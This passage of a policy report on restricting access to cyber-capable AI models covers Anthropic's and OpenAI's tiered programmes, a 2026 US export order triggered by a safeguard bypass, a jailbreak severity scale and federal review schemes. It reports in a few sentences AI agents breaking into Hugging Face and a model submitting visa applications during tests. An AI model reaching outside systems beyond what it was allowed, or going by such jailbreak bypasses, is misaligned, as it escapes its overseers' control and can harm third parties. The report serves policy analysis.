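A safety margin can also shrink. Anthropic later adjusted its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. In cyber, its rules on finding flaws depend partly on what competitors' models can do. Fable 5 may help find flaws that other widely available models would find, but it should not help find flaws they would miss. Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how it measures the advantage a model provides. A model that could have found Log4Shell before anyone else would have been very useful to attackers, but the same ability adds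 nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By this standard, Anthropic should relax its limits on finding flaws as rivals improve, so it already accepts part of the catch-up argument in its policy. It makes no similar allowance for writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out most.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also restricts access by user, but it has built separate models for cyber work. It reserved one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved users, and by June it was running a trusted-access programme. On 11 August it split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers called Blue and Red. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that partners in the higher tier would get a more advanced model. That model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, readily complies with requests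 for authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

OpenAI was by then preparing a stronger general model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the highest level on its scale of dangerous capabilities, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it began the release two days later. In *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Fadilpašić (2026) remarked on how soon the release followed the pause.

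OpenAI could release the model despite giving it the company's highest danger rating because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. AISI later found that Astra could take over a simulated network with automated protection, which gives the rating some independent support.

On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade press, reported that the model went first to a limited number of those customers. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

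If that is true, OpenAI's separate models have a security advantage. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's filters would in effect have Mythos 5, since the two are the same model. Someone who did the same to Astra would have a model at the Critical level, but not OpenAI's best cyber model.

OpenAI supported its claims for GPT-6 Cyber with a $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel. CyberScoop wrote that the model had developed exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch described patches for 948 potential issues, which would be much less alarming. In either case, the search cost about $1,270 per item, which many companies and well-funded criminals could afford.

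### Verification in place of a partner list

By August, Anthropic was looking for ways to help more defenders without letting them use Mythos 5 freely. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced that the model would run inside security products that return only a specific result, such as a list of suggested patches. Customers cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This removes much of the danger, but a list of flaws in widely used software is also valuable to an attacker. Anthropic intends its own product, Claude Security, for code the customer owns.

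On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser filters on the Opus and Sonnet models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier. By December the programme also covered Claude Mythos 5.2.

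Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that each require a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Attempts with a block | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
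| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The filters make a large difference, at least when nobody is trying to evade them. The success rate under Red Team Access is 68%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so this tier seems to restore the model's full ability on such tasks. The four completed attempts under Defense Access are less reassuring, because that tier is not supposed to cover offensive operations.

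Opus 5.5 without safeguards also scored higher than Mythos 5.1, which reached 61.7%. By October, Anthropic therefore had to restrict what each customer could do with any of its strong models, because restricting only its Mythos models could no longer contain the capability.

The two companies' programmes compare as follows:

| Programme | Who qualifies | How the company checks them | What it unlocks |
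|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Large technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software | Anthropic selected them, later in consultation with the US government | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work; two-day target | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
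| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing and strict account security; two-week target, with delays | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, with up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; no target | Tests of systems such as power grids, with the fewest blocks |
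| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | OpenAI's approval | Defensive work, within limits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers who do offensive testing | OpenAI's approval, with extra identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced or unreleased cyber models |

*Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for applicants, which get much stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems with permission, must document the company's security programme and the team's skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

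A photo ID identifies an applicant but reveals little about what they intend to do. Anthropic therefore also keeps records of use and can withdraw access. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Many of its other rules concern logins and devices, presumably because a criminal who could not pass the checks might steal an approved user's account.

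The US government has the most influence over the highest tier. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic vets each member of that tier together with the government. This is closer to soft nationalisation than the April arrangement was, because officials now help decide which individual organisations get the fewest restrictions. Anthropic still runs the lower tiers and sets their rules.

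### Publicity, scarce computing power and danger

Sceptics suspected from the start that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview for publicity. The company published a 244-page model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for a product that few people could use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without also selling the model. One would expect this from a publicity campaign, but also from a company trying to warn defenders.

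Independent tests are better evidence. AISI's trial on a simulated network showed that the capability was real. But Epoch AI doubted how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws, so Anthropic's announcement may have been misleading in emphasising the thousands it had found. None of these tests shows how much damage an unrestricted release would have done.

Results from the Glasswing partners are impressive but less independent. Anthropic says partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. Its own searches of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have been rated critical or high so far. The partner figures come from a survey of only some members, so the true number is probably higher. But the figures do not show how many of these flaws an older, generally available model would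 have found on the same budget.

Anthropic also acted in ways that would make little sense if it only wanted publicity. It doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, then sold a model whose refusals annoyed paying customers.

The companies restrict access partly for commercial reasons. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that selective access lets the companies keep control of their most cyber-capable models while making money from them, and gives them influence over which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic's filter against distillation protects its business as well as the public.

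Scarce computing power more plausibly explains part of what happened. Mythos Preview was expensive, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted it. Two months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public, with better filters and a 60% lower price. We can't tell from the timing alone whether the filters or the price cut mattered more.

The evidence is clearer for Fable 5. Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) attributes that plan to concerns about computing power and thinks competition from OpenAI made it untenable. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions but kept the cyber filters.

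Scarcity is a poor explanation for those filters, although it can explain quotas and high prices. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so a customer who gets past the filters pays no more per token. Since October, even individuals on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan have been able to use a Mythos model for defensive work if they pass the identity check, satisfy Anthropic that they do security work and pay for their usage.

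## The US export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. By that night, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. The United States had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. Lawyers and security specialists still disagree about whether the order was lawful and whether the evidence justified it.

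### From release to recall and back

Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Security agencies were also uneasy about the growth of Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 further organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. But according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved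 the release of Fable 5.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

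The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company says it had 90 minutes. The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm. Lutnick had barred only foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone.

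Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

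Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access immediately. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to admit its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with the government about them. The government therefore kept some influence over access after the formal control had ended.

### A letter in place of a rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. To control a new kind of technology, the bureau ordinarily publishes a rule and invites public comment. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect when the company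 receives the letter and applies only to that company.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick did not set out his reasoning in full. From the provisions he cited, it seems to run as follows:

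1. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).
2. The regulations let the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)).
3. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items to which these provisions apply.
4. A company that lets someone use a model over the internet releases the model to that person.
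5. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

For this purpose, a foreigner is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. By this reasoning, Anthropic exports Fable 5 to Canada when a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa sends the model a question.

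The military intelligence provision is a poor match for an order this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person because of that fear, whatever their country or purpose. Lutnick's order also did not cover American companies, so a foreign intelligence service could still open an account through an American front company. This weakens an argument Commerce could make for the order's breadth, that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade through front companies in other countries.

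Lutnick also gave no evidence that the risk was real. He named the risk that the regulation requires, which Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) notes that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

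### Whether using a model counts as receiving it

Much of the legal argument is about whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received any technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible on its face, but in his analysis this depends on what the government meant to control.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but Fable 5 customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

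The government might instead treat the model's dangerous answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item, so a working exploit might count. This would justify a ban on certain answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was in dispute.

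Rozenshtein also doubts the broadest possibility, that any use of the model counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to remote use. The bill would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered such use.

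Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at some of its contents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws on the published text and is more sceptical. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers, so the theory that answers are exports does not fit his letter well. The remaining claim is that access is a "release", but the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took a similar view of remote access and were still on its website.

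The government's best argument is probably distillation, because access to Fable 5's answers may in time give a foreign developer much of what makes the model valuable. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Under the deemed-export rule, giving a foreigner in the United States source code is an export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source. The essay argues that access to Fable 5 likewise should not count as an export just because someone could laboriously distill the model.

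The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers extract capabilities from its models by querying them systematically, so a court might have found this practice, known as distillation, a more practical threat than reverse engineering. But distillation concerns the training of rival models, whereas a bypass that helped users find flaws reportedly triggered the order.

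No court ruled on the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes the one customer lawsuit, which Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed on 23 June. Legion is American, but its development team includes Canadians who work in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

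The order was withdrawn a week after the filing, which left the court very little time to rule. A government that uses short-lived orders may therefore rarely have to defend them, and Commerce can try the same legal theory again because no court has ruled against it.

### What Amazon had found

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Fable 5 then identified some software flaws. They disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker.

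Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". We Got This Covered, citing Politico, reported that a White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. The NSA is competent to do so, but the only public evidence of what it verified is this anonymous official's claim.

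Anthropic reported very different results after two weeks of tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit only one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and has advised the US government on export controls, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. They reported no new flaws in real software. She thought the government had misread the research and overreacted.

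Her description supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, but it does not show the most that the bypass could have done. Strong and weak models can both succeed against easy targets, so a test of whether the bypass exposed the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart would have to use difficult, unfamiliar software and compare the results with those of weaker models. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such abilities. The government may have evidence that it did, but neither side has published enough for outsiders to check.

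The two sides also disagree about how the talks went. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that Commerce issued the order only after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. People close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details in the first call and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic may have been willing to improve the filter but not to withdraw the model within 90 minutes on evidence it had not seen.

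### The government's evidence and what it left unpublished

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a House hearing on 14 July. His written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), dealt with enforcement and staffing and did not mention Anthropic. In his answers, he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Jassy (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

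The timing of the order remains unexplained. Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June, and Lutnick's letter arrived the following afternoon. If the government started evaluating the bypass only after the call, it had roughly a day. If it started earlier, the order may have had more to do with the NSA's existing worries about Mythos than with Amazon's finding.

The form of the order is some evidence for the second possibility. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one, so banning foreigners is a strange way to address it. The ban makes more sense as a response to the list of foreign organisations with access to Mythos. Concern about that list would also explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which was never meant for the public. But officials consistently spoke of the bypass, and they may have just used the quickest legal power available.

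Kessler also told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that letters of this kind do not need such a review. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick of 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had pointed out that the act's section on emerging technologies has its own requirements for consultation and public notice. They asked whether Commerce had followed those requirements. Kessler's remark about such letters does not answer their question.

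The members asked twelve questions. They wanted to see the technical evaluations, to know whether Commerce had tested rival models by the same standard, and to learn what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The government published none of this in June, and the public knows the text of Lutnick's first letter only because journalists obtained it. Amazon's report is not public either.

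Without the evidence, it is hard to tell even what principle the government applied. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possibilities. A government can decide whether to restrict a model based on how much it adds to what adversaries could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic's defence assumes the first approach and is irrelevant under the second.

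Hoefer sees merits in both approaches. The case for the first is largely the catch-up argument. The case for the second is that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so one that waits for proof may act too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, because officials need not track what every other model in the world can do. But if the US government had applied it consistently, it would also have had to restrict GPT-5.5, which it reportedly had no plans to do.

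### A stricter filter and four commitments

Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts in June, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods, and the government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new filter against the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

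That figure covers one technique, and even a small failure rate can matter when an attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring for patterns of misuse might detect someone who kept trying.

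CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the old safeguards were in place at the time. It would also suggest that the new filter affected the politics of the dispute more than the overall risk.

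Anthropic made four commitments as well:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
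- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These build on nearly two years of cooperation, and the first may be a smaller change than it appears, since Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release. The published terms don't specify how long government testing will last or give officials a formal veto. But after the June order, Anthropic would probably hesitate to release a model over officials' objections.

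In a letter of 30 June seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. The same finding could be a minor fault to Anthropic and a cyber weapon to Sacks. Anthropic therefore began to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its first proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

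| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak makes even experts significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes much skilled work and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
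| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

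Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. The scale therefore uses the approach that favours Anthropic in this dispute. A government that objects to the capability itself would not accept a low score as a reason not to restrict the model.

The capability-gain criterion also becomes less useful as rivals catch up. If five developers each sell a model that can write the same dangerous exploit when jailbroken, a jailbreak of any one model scores low because it adds little to what attackers could get from the other four. Each company could then reasonably treat its own problem as minor, although attackers would be much better off than if none of the models could write the exploit. Comparing models still makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one, since withdrawing one of five would achieve little, but it is less helpful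 for deciding what all five should be allowed to do.

The proposal also lacks weights for combining the four scores and a threshold for government intervention. Anthropic described it as a work in progress. A scale that had both, scored by someone other than the developer, might have shortened the argument in June.

### What the government could do and what it wanted

The order is strong evidence of what a government can do to a company under its jurisdiction. Anthropic withdrew its best models worldwide less than five hours after receiving one letter, including from Americans whom the order did not cover. The government did not need to win a court case or publish its evidence. The letter could have this effect because Anthropic runs the models itself, whereas a similar letter could not have recalled published weights.

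The order is much weaker evidence that the government wants to keep strong models from the public. On the first day, an official told Axios that the model had to remain locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That resembles the staged release Leicht described. But when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the risk of diversion, so it is unclear whether better government security was ever a real condition for lifting them.

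The government also had reasons to end the order quickly. An official told Axios that President Trump did not want to hurt the industry, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI as a whole. Officials let Fable 5 return with a filter that Anthropic acknowledged could not stop every jailbreak. They had objected to a particular bypass and to Anthropic's handling of it, and they accepted general availability for a model of this class once Anthropic made concessions on both.

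One short episode cannot show how the administration would react to a worse case. The bypass was apparently minor, and the administration had a grudge against Anthropic. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5, or a serious attack carried out with it, could lead to a much longer ban. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, which is a reason not to treat either the order or its withdrawal as settled policy.

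The government may not need to use this power often. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without an export order. At the July hearing Rep. Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, as a 2 June executive order invites them to. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't come forward.

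## Government review before release in the United States and the European Union

The voluntary scheme that Bera asked about comes from an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The scheme invites developers to show the government their most cyber-capable models before release. The European Union has a statute instead. Its regulator can order a model off the market, but developers do not need permission to release one.

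### From a compulsory draft to a voluntary order

The administration had favoured rapid innovation over rules for AI developers but began to change course in the spring. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The White House also drafted an executive order that went much further, then dropped it in May. Few details of the draft are public, but Tech Jack Solutions, relying on unconfirmed press reports, says it would have required a 90-day review before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, and Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump in person.

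Under the order Trump signed, review is voluntary and can take up to 30 days. If the reports are right, developers got much of what they wanted, which is some evidence that security agencies don't always get more control when they want it.

### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the NSA the central role. The review works like this:

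1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask for that decision while the model is still under development.
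4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although press accounts usually describe them as coming before "release". General availability may come later, and the order does not limit how long the partners' stage lasts. This is close to the staged release Leicht described, except that the developer can decline.

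The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that Trump chose an intelligence agency to make the decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The criteria are classified, so the public cannot comment on them and a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The firm adds that developers outside the United States may get into difficulty at home if they submit models to an American intelligence agency.

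The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run with companies that volunteer. It coordinates searches so that participants don't interfere with each other, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. This could reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws, but the order sets no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that a company reports before it is patched. By August the White House had launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered defence, according to The Next Web. This may be the same clearinghouse under another name.

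Part of the order would widen access. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defenders are the least likely to qualify for a developer's own partner list.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer, because another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

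### A framework that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House declined to publish the framework. Officials let companies read the final version but not scan or photograph it, so industry participants have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

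The public details come from people who attended the briefings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer does not publish the weights, and must combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two terms. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that limits employees' access and logs every user. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they asked companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible.

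It is harder to establish who has joined, because there does not seem to be a public list of members. AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part, but a company can attend a briefing without agreeing to submit its models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House had announced no agreements after the meeting. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

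The framework excludes open-weight models, which leaves a large gap. It explicitly does not restrict them after release, and it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the talks said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework therefore does not slow the rivals on whom the catch-up argument depends. Officials told companies that they might extend it to open models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), but developers could still decline a voluntary review.

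There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because publishing them would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers tune a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not justify hiding the rules on confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners, which the order did not classify. An official told Axios only that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

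People with quite different politics have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, complained in Fortune (2026) that rules to protect the public do not work if only the companies can read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually objects to regulation, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Rep. Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight under civilian leadership.

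Outsiders may also learn less from government testing than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

### The September accord and the task force

By autumn the administration was also worried about AI models reaching outside systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached outside systems. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety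 commitments*, calls the same four promises the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that signed the accord will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it independently, and a board committee will oversee all of this.

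None of these promises concerns who may use a model, so the accord has little direct effect on general availability. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* notes that the accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model.

The accord may still have some legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it partly because the promises are public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might punish a signatory that broke its promises.

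On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which some writers call the Super Intelligence Task Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the force commissioned a study of AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules.

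The task force had acted before that meeting. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to this incident. The task force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the task force, is to build the system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

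### Whether companies can still refuse

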